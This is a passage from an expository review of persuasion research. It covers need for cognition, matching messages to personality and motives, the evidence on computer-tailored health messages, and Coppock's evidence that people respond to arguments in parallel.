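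The example also shows that a campaigner might gain little from knowing someone's need for cognition. The strong arguments work better on both readers, so both should get them. The information becomes useful when good arguments are scarce, because a weak case does less badly with people who won't examine it.

Need for cognition should matter most when nothing else determines how hard people think. Briñol and Petty cite experiments in which people low in need for cognition examined the arguments because the issue affected them personally, the source seemed untrustworthy or the message was surprising. Distraction can prevent even people high in need for cognition from thinking about a message. A message that suits a recipient's motives may also encourage closer reading, but *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) describes research in which such messages were more persuasive only if their arguments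 were strong.

Thinking more also doesn't always mean thinking fairly. Briñol and Petty report that mood can bias the thoughts of people high in need for cognition. These people also tend to hold stronger attitudes to begin with. In a 1998 study of pairs who had to reach a decision together, they were better at persuading their partners and more resistant to being persuaded by them. This resistance is closer to a general trait than anything in the invented example, and it suggests that need for cognition affects the person term too, at least on subjects that people have already thought about.

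### The comprehensive exam experiment

The classic test is an experiment that Cacioppo, Petty and Morris published in 1983. They gave students the need for cognition questionnaire and invited those who scored in the top or bottom third to take part. The students, a little over a hundred, read a proposal that undergraduates at their own university should have to pass a comprehensive exam. Half the students in each group read strong arguments for the exam and half read weak ones. They then rated how good the arguments were and how much the arguments had persuaded them.

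All the students preferred the strong arguments, but the gap was wider among those high in need for cognition. Argument quality explained 59% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The extra difference that quality made to students high in need for cognition (the interaction) explained 17% on the same measure. Both figures are very large for social psychology. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary of the data, students high in need for cognition also viewed the exam itself more favourably after strong arguments than after weak ones, while those low in it were less sensitive to the difference.

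Two features of the design probably made the interaction look larger than it would be in the general population. Cacioppo and colleagues left out the middle third of participants, so the people they compared were unusually far apart on the trait. They also used ratings of the argument, which are more closely tied to its quality than attitudes to the proposal are, since a reader can recognise a good argument for an exam and still not want to sit it.

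### The replications

Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten well-known psychology experiments, retested the finding on 2,365 people at 20 sites. Participants again rated strong arguments above weak ones, but argument quality now explained only about 3% of the variation. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of the gap. The result was the same when the researchers compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as the 1983 study had done.

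The replication used a shortened questionnaire of six statements, with a reliability of .67 compared with .87 for the original scale. Less reliable measurement can hide real relationships, but this drop should reduce the variation explained by only about a quarter, far too little to make a 17% effect disappear. The interaction was also, if anything, smaller at the sites where argument quality mattered more. It should have been larger there if the problem was that the strong and weak arguments were too similar for keen thinkers to notice much difference.

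Petty and Cacioppo pointed to other possible weaknesses in the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then compared the Many Labs procedure with a revised one in an experiment, and found the interaction only with the revised procedure. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. Some of them had been on the team that failed to find the effect, but this time they found that people high in need for cognition did respond more to argument quality with the revised procedure.

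Ebersole and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the 1983 study. They estimated f², the variation explained by the interaction divided by the variation left unexplained, at 0.025. The interaction therefore accounted for about 2.4% of these two amounts combined, with a plausible range from 0.6% to 5.3%, compared with 17% in 1983. They also found no clear evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the original Many Labs one, so the reason for the earlier failure remains uncertain. The difference between the procedures may be real but too small to detect with 1,219 people, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

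Together, these experiments make it likely that people who enjoy thinking are somewhat more sensitive to the quality of arguments. They give little support to the idea that a persuader could use a need for cognition score to predict much about how a particular person will respond.

### One trait in several roles

Petty and Cacioppo's model also gives a different account of self-esteem. Briñol and Petty propose that its role depends on how much people are thinking:

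- When people think little, self-esteem can act as a cue. Someone with high self-esteem may assume that their own opinion is at least as good as the speaker's and ignore the message.
- At moderate levels of thinking, self-esteem may affect how closely people examine a message. In a 1971 study by Skolnick and Heslin, argument quality made more difference to people with high self-esteem, perhaps because they felt confident enough to judge for themselves.
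- When people think a lot, self-esteem may bias their thoughts or affect how much they trust them.

Briñol and Petty tested the last idea by giving people strong or weak arguments and measuring their self-esteem afterwards. People with high self-esteem were more persuaded by strong arguments than people with low self-esteem, but less persuaded by weak ones. Probably everyone had favourable thoughts about the strong arguments and unfavourable thoughts about the weak ones, but people with high self-esteem trusted their own thoughts more. McGuire's model doesn't easily explain this result, because both groups had read the same message and which group was more persuaded depended on how good its arguments were.

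But a trait that can act as a cue, a spur to thinking, a bias or a source of confidence can produce almost any pattern, so the objection to McGuire applies at least as strongly here. Petty and Cacioppo's answer, which resembles his, is that the situation determines how much people think, and this determines which role a trait plays. Researchers can control the amount of thinking, for example by distracting some participants or telling others that the exam will start next year, and then predict the result. Timing offers a further test. Briñol and Petty expect self-esteem to bias people's thoughts if something reminds them of it before they read a message, and to affect their confidence in those thoughts if the reminder comes afterwards. Some of the other roles they suggest are still conjectures. For instance, they propose that people might reject a message simply because they think they are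 cleverer than its author, but note that nobody had tested this explicitly.

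## The view that messages work better when they fit the recipient

If the same trait can make a person easier to persuade with one message and harder with another, asking which messages persuade which people may be more useful than asking who is persuadable. Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol, Jacob Teeny and others have taken this approach. In *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) call matching an appeal to its recipient one of the most reliable ways to strengthen it, but they also describe cases in which matching backfires.

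The idea dates from the 1950s, when psychologists such as Daniel Katz argued that people hold attitudes because the attitudes serve some purpose. One person may support the local theatre because the plays are good, and another because their friends approve. Praise for next season's plays gives the first person another reason to support the theatre but gives the second almost none. The two people need different arguments, even though neither is harder to persuade in general.

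### What can be matched

A persuader can match a message's content, its source or the setting in which people receive it to the recipient. A food bank looking for volunteers could promise "You'll meet people from all over the city" in one leaflet and "Three hours of your time will feed forty families" in another. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, cite research on volunteering in which messages about making contacts worked better on people with social goals, and messages about the benefits to society on people with altruistic ones. The food bank could also keep the text and change who signs it, or hand the leaflet out at a street party instead of posting it.

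The table gives examples of recipient characteristics that a message might match.

| Characteristic | Recipient | Message that should suit |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | An extravert | A phone advertisement that promises excitement |
| Motive | Someone who mainly wants to avoid harm | "Not exercising leads to illness" rather than "exercise leads to good health" |
| Values | Someone who puts family before self | An appeal to what relatives would gain |
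| Basis of the attitude | Someone whose opinion of running rests on how it feels | A description of a pleasant run rather than figures on heart disease |
| Identity | A woman | A leaflet with the label "for women" |

The match between a message and its recipient can be superficial. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) includes cases where a persuader says that a message is for women without changing its content.

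Many experiments on matching use a trait called self-monitoring. High self-monitors care about social approval, while low self-monitors care more about acting in line with their own beliefs. In 1985 Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono showed both groups advertisements for several products, some describing the image a buyer would gain and others the product's quality. The image advertisements influenced high self-monitors more, and the quality advertisements influenced low self-monitors more.

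### How a match can persuade

Briñol and Petty explain matching with the same model they apply to self-esteem. In this model, a match can have different effects depending on how much people are thinking and when they notice the match. The table shows what their account implies for strong and weak arguments.

| Effect of the match | When it should occur | With strong arguments | With weak arguments |
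|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a simple cue | People are thinking little | Helps | Helps |
| Makes people read more closely | Nothing else has made them think a lot or a little | Helps | Hurts |
| Biases their thoughts | People are already thinking hard | Helps | Helps |
| Raises confidence in their thoughts | People have thought hard and then notice the match | Helps | Hurts |

When a match acts as a cue, people don't need to put effort into judging the arguments. A low self-monitor who hears that a proposal fits their values may assume it is good, even if they have taken in little else.

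When people are willing to think but have no strong reason to, a matched message can seem more relevant and worth reading carefully. Petty and Duane Wegener tested this in 1998 with image and quality appeals that contained either strong or weak arguments. The promised beauty or effectiveness was lasting in the strong version and momentary in the weak one. Argument strength affected people's attitudes more when the appeal matched their level of self-monitoring.

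This is why a match can backfire. In an invented example, a mismatched advertisement moves readers by 4 points if its arguments are strong and 2 points if they are weak, because readers barely notice the difference. A matched advertisement, which they read closely, moves them by 6 points if its arguments are strong and 0 if they are weak. Matching therefore makes the advertisement 2 points more persuasive when its arguments are strong, but 2 points less persuasive when they are weak.

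Researchers can also create a match by changing the recipient. In the experiments in *A match made in the laboratory*, people first did a task that brought to mind a trait such as extraversion, or a stereotype, and then read strong or weak advertisements that did or did not match it. The advantage over measuring personality is that the experimenter can assign people to a match at random.

If people are already thinking hard, a matched message can't make them think much more, but it can bias what they think. High self-monitors, for example, are more motivated to come up with favourable thoughts about an appeal to image. Bias and closer reading have the same result when the arguments are strong, so researchers need to include weak arguments to tell them apart. Readers notice the flaws in weak arguments when they read more closely, but a favourable bias helps them excuse those flaws.

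A match between source and recipient can also affect how much people trust thoughts they have already had. In experiments by Evans and Clark (2012), which Briñol and Petty describe, high self-monitors were more confident in their thoughts when the source was attractive, and low self-monitors were more confident when it was credible. High self-monitors also relied more on their thoughts when the source was attractive, which increased persuasion if those thoughts were favourable and reduced it if they were unfavourable.

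Santos and colleagues (2014) tested a match between the recipient and a video game unrelated to the message. Participants read strong or weak arguments about a fictional company, then played a violent game, *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, or a more neutral one. Aggressive people who played the violent game, and unaggressive people who played the neutral one, relied more on their earlier thoughts about the company, so they were more favourable to it after strong arguments and less favourable after weak ones. Results like this need replication because they depend on a combination of three factors: the person, the game and the quality of the arguments. The simpler combination of need for cognition and argument quality produced a much smaller effect in large replications than in the original study.

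One way a match may increase confidence is by making people's thoughts "feel right". Someone focused on avoiding harm may find a warning about illness easier to process than a promise of fitness, and take that ease as a sign that their reaction to the warning is correct. If so, feeling right should strengthen objections as well as agreement, and a person who thinks the warning is nonsense would become more certain that it is.

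Most of these predictions are the same when the arguments are good, because a match should then help however people process it. To predict a match's effect with weak arguments, a persuader would have to know how hard the recipients will think and when they will notice the match, and few campaigners know either.

### When a match misfires

A message matched to its recipient can fail even when its arguments are strong, because people may notice the matching and resent it. A leaflet that mentions a reader's loneliness might be relevant, but the reader may wonder how the sender knew and what the sender wants. A reader who suspects manipulation has a reason to look for flaws in the message.

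Matching by group also risks misjudging individuals. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that many Americans hold more collectivist than individualist values, although researchers often describe the United States as the world's most individualistic country. A campaign that sends every American an appeal to independence will therefore be mismatched to many of them. Members of a minority who get an appeal based on their supposed values may also see it as a stereotype, and some may object even if the guess is right.

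Albarracín and Zhou see a danger in a different kind of match, between a message and the belief it aims to change. They propose that a direct message works well on people who have no opinion yet, but provokes counterarguments from people who already hold a conflicting belief. An indirect message may work better on the second group. In experiments by Calabrese and Albarracín, people read the false claim that genetically modified foods cause cancer. Some then read a denial, while others read something positive about the foods, such as that they could reduce hunger. In one experiment, the claim about hunger weakened belief in the cancer link without mentioning it. Albarracín and Zhou acknowledge that researchers are only beginning to compare such strategies.

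### Five advertisements for one phone

In *Personalized Persuasion*, a well-known test of matching messages to personality, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each of the Big Five traits. The version for extraverts promised excitement, and the one for people low in emotional stability promised safety. They recruited 324 people, according to *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and rated how effective each advertisement was. They rated an advertisement as more effective the better it suited their personality.

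Each person rated all five advertisements, so the design can separate the effect of fit from a general liking for advertisements and from differences in how well the five were written. Neither of these would link extraversion to a preference for the extravert version over the other four.

The ratings are weaker evidence about persuasion. People can admire an advertisement without wanting the phone, and people who see five versions side by side can compare them, which ordinary customers can't. The study also had no advertisement written for everyone, so it could not show whether the matched version would have worked better than a good general one.

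### The 702 tests of motivational matching

In a much larger test, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined the results of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants in total. They included experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs, values or similar motives, and excluded those that matched messages only to facts such as age or to beliefs about risk. All the experiments assigned messages at random and appeared by December 2018.

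On average, matched messages did better than the messages they were compared with (r = .20, 95% confidence interval .18 to .22). The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the median effect that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for choices about how to write a message.

The table shows the results for each outcome. The direct comparisons are between people who got a matched message and people who got a different one. The crossed comparisons come from experiments with two kinds of recipient and two messages, and measure how much better each kind responds to the message matched to it.

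| Outcome | Direct comparisons, r (studies) | Crossed comparisons, r (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | .21 (364) | .24 (180) |
| Intentions | .19 (369) | .23 (199) |
| Behaviour that people reported | .08 (56) | .20 (5) |
| Behaviour that researchers observed or took from records | .18 (62) | .23 (15) |

Matching seems to affect what people do as well as what they think, although far fewer studies measured behaviour. The direct effect on reported behaviour is less than half the effect on observed behaviour, which is odd because people can more easily exaggerate what they report. The two sets of studies probably differ in other ways. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that many of their smaller estimates rely heavily on trials on smoking, which is hard to change. They also found that the benefit of matching declined over time.

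#### The spread of results

Results vary widely around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated that 95% of true effects lie between −.38 and .66, a range from serious harm to a very large benefit. If the effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about a quarter are below zero. Results also varied about as much within studies as between them, so a persuader who copies a successful experiment but changes the wording or the outcome can't count on a similar result.

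This is a spread across experimental results, and doesn't directly measure how much individuals differ. Some of it probably comes from messages that were poorly written or tailored to things the recipients didn't care about.

#### Publication bias

The average effect would be too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They compared journal articles with dissertations, which students usually have to finish whatever they find, and detected no overall difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, but only slightly.

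They also ran 152 tests of whether features such as poor randomisation or incomplete reporting were associated with larger or smaller effects. Of the 32 statistically significant results, 18 suggested that the effects were overestimated and 14 that they were underestimated. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 152 independent tests, so some of these features probably matter, but they don't all bias the average in the same direction.

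The crossed comparisons were more concerning because many of them only just reached statistical significance, which can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that works. Researchers who study matching usually treat a crossed result as the main evidence for their hypothesis, so their motive to find an effect is strongest there. The direct comparisons showed no such pattern. The true average is therefore probably positive, but the higher figures in the last column of the table may be inflated.

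#### How much of the effect comes from the person

Many of these experiments matched the message to the product or situation rather than to lasting differences between people. For example, advertisements do better when they emphasise taste for chocolate and nutrition for granola bars. A company that learns this can send everyone the same advertisement for each product. In the four-part sum, the gain therefore belongs to the message term rather than to fit.

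Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average r of .22 for matching messages to the context, which includes products and temporary motives that experimenters had induced, and .17 for matching them to the person. The average was also .17 when researchers measured people's characteristics directly, and .14 when they inferred them from membership of a group such as a nationality, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant. This is surprising, since a guess based on nationality must often be wrong, but the two sets of studies also differed in which characteristics they matched and how.

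The average effect of matching also depended on the comparison message. It was .30 when that message conflicted with the recipient's motives and .17 when it was generic. Part of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore be harm from the mismatched message. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) demonstrated this harm in two experiments.

The evidence also comes mostly from settings that favour matching. In 64% of the studies, the participants were students, and effects were larger for short messages seen only once. For patients and people at risk of an illness, the average effect was below .10. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left out a very large study of personality advertisements on Facebook, partly because its uneven groups suggested that people had not been assigned at random.

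### Matching to traits that people are sure of

The results may be uneven partly because researchers match messages to traits that matter little to the people who have them. Two people may get the same score for extraversion even though one is certain of being an extravert and the other has never thought about it and could easily have answered differently. Briñol, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, argue that a message matched to extraversion should work better on the first person. They review research in which traits predicted judgements and behaviour better when people were confident they had them, and new studies in which taking certainty into account strengthened the effect of a match.

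A persuader who followed this advice would measure both the trait and how sure people are of it, and might match one person's message to extraversion and another's to a political value. This should produce fewer but better matches. Matching from a distance would also be harder, because a record of what someone buys or reads may suggest that they are extraverted without showing how sure they are of it. If matching works mainly on people who are sure of the trait, its average effect on a population will depend on how many such people there are.

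## The case from computer-tailored health messages

Health educators have been fitting messages to individuals for longer than most other persuaders, and they judge the results by whether people quit smoking, exercise more or go for a mammogram. A general leaflet on smoking has to cover every reader's reasons and worries, so much of it is irrelevant to any one reader. Since about 1990, researchers have used computers to write each person a letter that leaves out the irrelevant parts. If messages work better when they fit the reader, these letters should change more people's behaviour than the leaflet.

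### How a computer writes the letter

Designers first work out what stops people from changing. For smoking, *One size does not fit all* lists readiness to quit, nicotine addiction and confidence about quitting. The designers then write a questionnaire with fixed answers, because they have to prepare text for every answer in advance. If 90 out of 100 smokers give one of five reasons for wanting to quit, and the other ten each have a reason of their own, the designers must decide whether ten more passages are worth writing. The passages go into a message library. A program applies if/then rules to each person's answers to pick passages from the library, then assembles them into a letter or web page.

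The table follows an invented smoker, Carol, through two of the questions. The rules resemble those in *The Effects of Computer-Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages in Family Practice Settings* (Strecher, Kreuter and colleagues, 1994).

| Question | Carol's answer | What her letter contains | What a different answer would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you interested in quitting in the next six months? | Yes | Her own reasons for quitting, and help with whatever might stop her | "No": the risks of smoking and the benefits of quitting |
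| What might stop you? | Gaining weight | Ways to avoid snacking in the first weeks | "Stress": ways to relax without a cigarette |

The database might store Carol's worry about her weight as a 3 in the field for barriers. The matching rule is "if the barrier is 3, insert the passage on weight gain". If she leaves the question blank, the program can insert a general passage about barriers instead. Designers have to test the rules carefully, because a faulty one could make the program recommend vigorous exercise to someone with a serious heart condition.

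A small library of passages can produce many different letters. An exercise programme with 8 passages on barriers, 6 on goals, 10 on types of exercise, 7 on risks and 6 on benefits has only 37 passages, but choosing one on each topic gives 8 × 6 × 10 × 7 × 6 = 20,160 possible letters. People's answers also vary a lot. *One size does not fit all* applied the rules of a smoking programme to 190 smokers in Missouri and found that 186 would have received different combinations of passages.

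That result doesn't show that smokers who give different answers need different letters. Carol might have quit just as readily after reading about stress. Tailoring is also pointless when everyone has the same problem. If people want a screening test and simply don't know that a clinic offers it, the same announcement will work for all of them.

### An early trial

Strecher and colleagues tested tailored letters on 72 smokers aged 40 to 65 at a family practice in North Carolina. Half got a tailored letter, and half got a general letter adapted from a National Cancer Institute pamphlet. Both kinds came with a cover letter from the doctor, looked alike and were about the same length. The comparison is fair because smokers who got the general letter received just as much attention.

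Four months later, the researchers reached 51 of the smokers by telephone. In the tailored group, 5 of 24 people (20.8%) said they had quit, compared with 2 of 27 (7.4%) in the general group. The difference was statistically significant only among people who smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day, of whom 4 had quit with the tailored letter and 1 with the general one. Strecher and colleagues had predicted that lighter smokers would benefit more, since a letter can do little about heavy nicotine dependence, but this result is very fragile because it depends on only five people who quit.

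Their second trial followed up 197 smokers who were interested in quitting. Among the lighter smokers, 19.1% of those who got a tailored letter had quit after six months, compared with 7.3% of those who didn't. This time the comparison group received no letter, so the trial can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of getting any letter. Many later trials have the same weakness.

### Three ways to tailor

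A tailored letter differs from a general one in several ways at once. Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, distinguish three strategies: signalling that the message is personal, giving people feedback about themselves, and matching the content to the causes of their behaviour.

Carol's name at the top of the letter signals that it is personal, as does a line such as "We wrote this for you, based on your answers." Hawkins and colleagues call this strategy personalisation, using the word more narrowly than usual. The strategy is meant to make her pay attention.

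Feedback is information about Carol herself. *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2010), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's summary of the framework, lists three types. Feedback can describe her ("You smoke 15 cigarettes a day"), compare her with others ("That is more than most smokers your age") or evaluate what she does ("That is enough to damage your health").

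Content matching selects material according to what most affects her behaviour, which might be what she knows, what she expects to happen if she quits, what the people around her think, or whether she has the confidence and skills to quit. The passage on weight gain is an example.

The distinction helps explain why persuasion effects differ. A line that calls the letter personal might make everyone a little more attentive, in which case a campaigner could improve a general letter by adding it. Feedback requires facts about the reader, but people might respond to any accurate remark about themselves. Content matching most clearly depends on fit, because it assumes that Carol will do better with the passage on weight and another smoker with the passage on stress.

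According to the CDC, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that messages may work best when they combine all three strategies. That is reasonable advice for a campaign, but a trial that combines them can't show which one caused the effect.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined studies of printed materials. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) covered smoking, physical activity, diet and mammography. The table compares their results with those of a later meta-analysis of web programmes.

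| Type of programme | Studies | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 57 | 58,454 | Several kinds | r = .074, a d of about 0.15 |
| Computer-tailored, in any medium | 88 | 106,243 | No tailoring | Benefits for all four behaviours |
| Web | 40 | 20,180 | No tailoring | d = 0.14 at the end of the programme; 0.16 at later follow-up (21 studies) |

These effects are small. The figure for print is well below the average r of .20 that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found for matching messages to motives, but almost the same as the .08 in their direct comparisons of reported behaviour.

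Krebs and colleagues found that effects shrank after a programme ended. In the web studies, effects seem to have grown, but only about half of those studies had a later follow-up, and that half may have tested better programmes.

*Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, a review of research on cancer screening, cites the meta-analysis by Krebs and colleagues, in which 56% of women who received tailored messages had regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups. The effect was small, with tailored programmes leading to about six more women per hundred being screened.

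Fewer people change their behaviour when the change is difficult. In *How do tailored and non-tailored internet-based interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, a summary of clinical evidence, Kavirajan (2018) reports that 148 in 1,000 smokers quit with a tailored internet programme, compared with 129 in 1,000 without an active programme, a difference of about two per hundred.

The same standardised effect can mean more or fewer extra people acting, depending on how many would have acted anyway. By a common conversion, an r of .074 means about seven extra people per hundred if 50 would have acted anyway, but about two if six would have.

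Two extra quitters per hundred is a modest effect for one letter, but a program can write to a million smokers as easily as to a thousand. At that rate, a million letters would lead 20,000 more people to quit. A good counsellor would probably persuade a larger share of the smokers they met, but could meet far fewer.

### Tailoring or extra contact?

A comparison group "without tailoring" may have received a general message or no message. Even when both groups get a message, researchers often contact the tailored group more times. Cochrane's *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?*, a 2019 review of 75 trials by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, separated these cases. All the trials followed smokers for at least six months. The risk ratio in the table is the share of people who quit in the first group divided by the share in the second, so 1.34 means a 34%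 higher quit rate in the first group.

| Comparison | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untailored materials against nothing | 11 | 13,241 | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.37) |
| Tailored materials against nothing | 10 | 14,359 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Tailored against untailored, with more mailings for the tailored group | 9 | 14,166 | 1.42 (1.20 to 1.68) |
| Tailored against untailored, with equal contact | 10 | 11,024 | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.30) |

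With equal contact, the advantage of tailoring falls from 42% to 7%, and the remaining 7% could easily be due to chance. Extra contact probably explains much of the gap between the two figures, because each letter about smoking is a reminder to quit, whatever it contains.

The rows come from different trials, however, so they are only roughly comparable. Tailored materials did slightly better against untailored ones (1.42) than against nothing (1.34), which would make little sense if the trials were otherwise alike.

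The equal-contact trials are also consistent with a small benefit. If 7 in 100 smokers quit after an untailored booklet, a ratio of 1.07 means half an extra quitter per hundred, with a confidence interval from about one fewer to two more. Dividing the ratio for tailored materials versus nothing by the ratio for untailored materials versus nothing gives 1.13, or about one extra quitter per hundred, although this calculation doesn't correct for extra contact. *Internet based interventions for smoking cessation*, another Cochrane review, found a ratio of 1.17 in three trials that compared tailored with untailored online messages, but the confidence interval (0.97 to 1.41) again included no difference.

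The evidence for tailoring is more favourable among smokers who also receive advice in person. In 11 trials, untailored materials added nothing to face-to-face advice (a ratio of 0.99). In two trials with 1,839 participants, adding tailored materials to brief advice raised quitting by 72% (a ratio of 1.72). The interval was wide (1.17 to 2.53), and these trials didn't compare the tailored materials with untailored ones.

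A defender of tailoring could reply that extra contact is sometimes part of the method. A programme can't respond to Carol's first two weeks without cigarettes unless it asks her how they went. Krebs and colleagues found that programmes which reassessed people and updated their messages became more effective over time, compared with programmes that assessed them only once. But repeated questions also remind people of their goal. To separate the effect of updated messages from the effect of reminders, researchers would need a comparison group that answered the same questions and received just as many general messages.

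*Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions* (2025) covers more recent programmes that continually adjust their messages about exercise and diet for people with chronic diseases. Many participants improved, but the evidence that they improved more than control groups was inconclusive. If most of the benefit comes from contact rather than tailoring, a health service might do better to send the same good booklet three times than to pay for a questionnaire and a message library.

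### Which strategy does the work

Most trials test a complete programme, so they can't show which tailoring strategy works best. *Tailoring for Health Literacy in the Design and Development of eHealth Interventions* reviewed 31 trials of tailored against untailored digital programmes and found that most relied on content matching, but its popularity doesn't show that it works better than the other strategies.

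*Technology Adds New Principles to Persuasive Psychology* (Dijkstra, 2006) tested the strategies one at a time on 202 students who smoked. It compared standard information with three tailored messages, one using only personalisation, one using only feedback and one using only adaptation of the content. The design is good, but with about 50 students per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.56 standard deviations, almost four times the average effect of tailored print.

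The trial in *Web-based smoking-cessation programs* was much larger, with 1,866 smokers who also received nicotine patches. It varied five features of an online programme:

- how closely the researchers tailored a story about someone who had quit
- how closely they tailored messages about what quitting would bring
- how closely they tailored messages about the smoker's ability to quit
- how personal the source of the messages seemed
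- whether people received the material once or several times

Five features with two versions each make 32 possible programmes. The researchers used a selection of these and randomly assigned each smoker to one, so every participant contributed to the test of every feature. Six months later, they asked who had gone the past week without smoking. The closely tailored story and the more personal source made the most difference. People who received more of the three closely tailored components were also more likely to have quit.

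Because the trial varied the number of contacts separately, extra contact can't easily explain these results. They are the best evidence here that tailoring itself can help people quit, and they suggest that both signalling and content matter. The personal source may have worked equally well on everyone, in which case its effect isn't evidence for fit. The story is more promising evidence for fit, but a closely tailored story may also be more detailed and vivid than a loosely tailored one. Testing a mismatched story with just as much detail would help to separate the effect of fit from that of detail.

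## The view that people respond much alike

Tailoring may add so little because most people respond to the same things. On this view, a good argument moves nearly everyone a small distance towards its conclusion, whatever their personality, party or starting opinion. Coppock has made the fullest case for this view and calls the pattern "persuasion in parallel". The main rival in political science is motivated reasoning, the theory that people interpret information to reach the conclusion they want. Some versions of that theory predict backlash, in which people who oppose a message move further away from its position.

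### Level and change

Coppock's argument depends on the difference between a group's level of support for a policy and how much a message changes that support. In this invented example, voters in two groups read an argument for a higher minimum wage, an argument against it, or nothing.

| | Argument against | No argument | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in favour | 25% | 30% | 35% |
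| Democrats in favour | 65% | 70% | 75% |

On a graph, the two rows would form parallel lines. Each argument moves both parties by 5 points, so the gap between them stays at 40 points. An observer who saw only the gap might conclude that the other side never listens. If Republicans read only the argument against and Democrats only the argument for, the gap would grow to 50 points, although the two parties are equally persuadable.

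Opinion polls sometimes show opposing groups changing their views by similar amounts. In April 1998, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed that President Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 groups that the Pew Research Center polled, but it rose more among Democrats (28 points) than among Republicans (16 points), so the gap between the parties grew from about 22 points to 34. On abortion, the parties have moved in opposite directions since about 1990. Coppock doesn't base the argument on such trends, because the parties may have seen different messages and some people changed party.

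### Why responses might be similar

In an earlier dissertation, Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, explained similar responses with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose one person thinks the chance that a higher minimum wage costs jobs is 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and another thinks it is 80% (4 to 1). They read a study whose result would be twice as probable if the claim were true, so their odds double, to 1 to 2 (33%) and 8 to 1 (89%). Both have moved in the direction the evidence supports, by 13 and 9 percentage points, but they still disagree.

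This works only if they agree on how strong the evidence is. If one of them thinks the economist is biased, that person's ratio will be close to 1 and the study will hardly change their view. Parallel persuasion is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule, but the rule doesn't predict it. Druckman raises this problem in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the finished book.

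### The survey experiments

The dissertation drew on 20 survey experiments, in which the average message moved opinion by 0.21 standard deviations. Coppock divided people by demographics, prior attitudes and combinations of the two, and found no group that moved away from the message. The later book covers 23 experiments and also found no backlash.

Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form, which Coppock readily gives up, is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. If a message moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a large enough experiment will detect the difference, though it may not matter much politically. The weak form is only that information doesn't move some people towards the position it supports and others away from it.

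An intermediate claim is that effects are about the same size, but some of the effects described this way differ by large ratios. The flat-tax article moved Republicans in the online sample twice as far as Democrats. Ten days later, the remaining effects were 0.91 points for Republicans and 0.32 for Democrats on the seven-point scale, a ratio of nearly three to one. Among 518 policy professionals, the immediate effects were 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. In the discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asks whether a message that moves one party two or three times as far as the other persuades in parallel.

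Coppock answers that survey scales record opinions only roughly. A Democrat who strongly opposes a flat tax may soften a little and still tick "strongly oppose", so equal changes in opinion can produce unequal changes in answers. That is true, but a rough scale can also hide differences in how much people's opinions change.

Better evidence that people respond alike comes from experiments that researchers ran twice. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on paid online volunteers, using 101,745 responses in all. They estimated effects for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. Most groups' effects were close to the average for their experiment. Most of the groups that responded most strongly the first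 time did not do so in the repeat, which suggests that many of the apparent differences between groups were due to chance.

### Fifty-nine tests of campaign advertisements

The largest single test of the view took place during the 2016 US presidential election. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments run in 29 weeks between March and November. Each week, the researchers recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Viewers then rated the candidate from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. The study included 59 comparisons, 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people.

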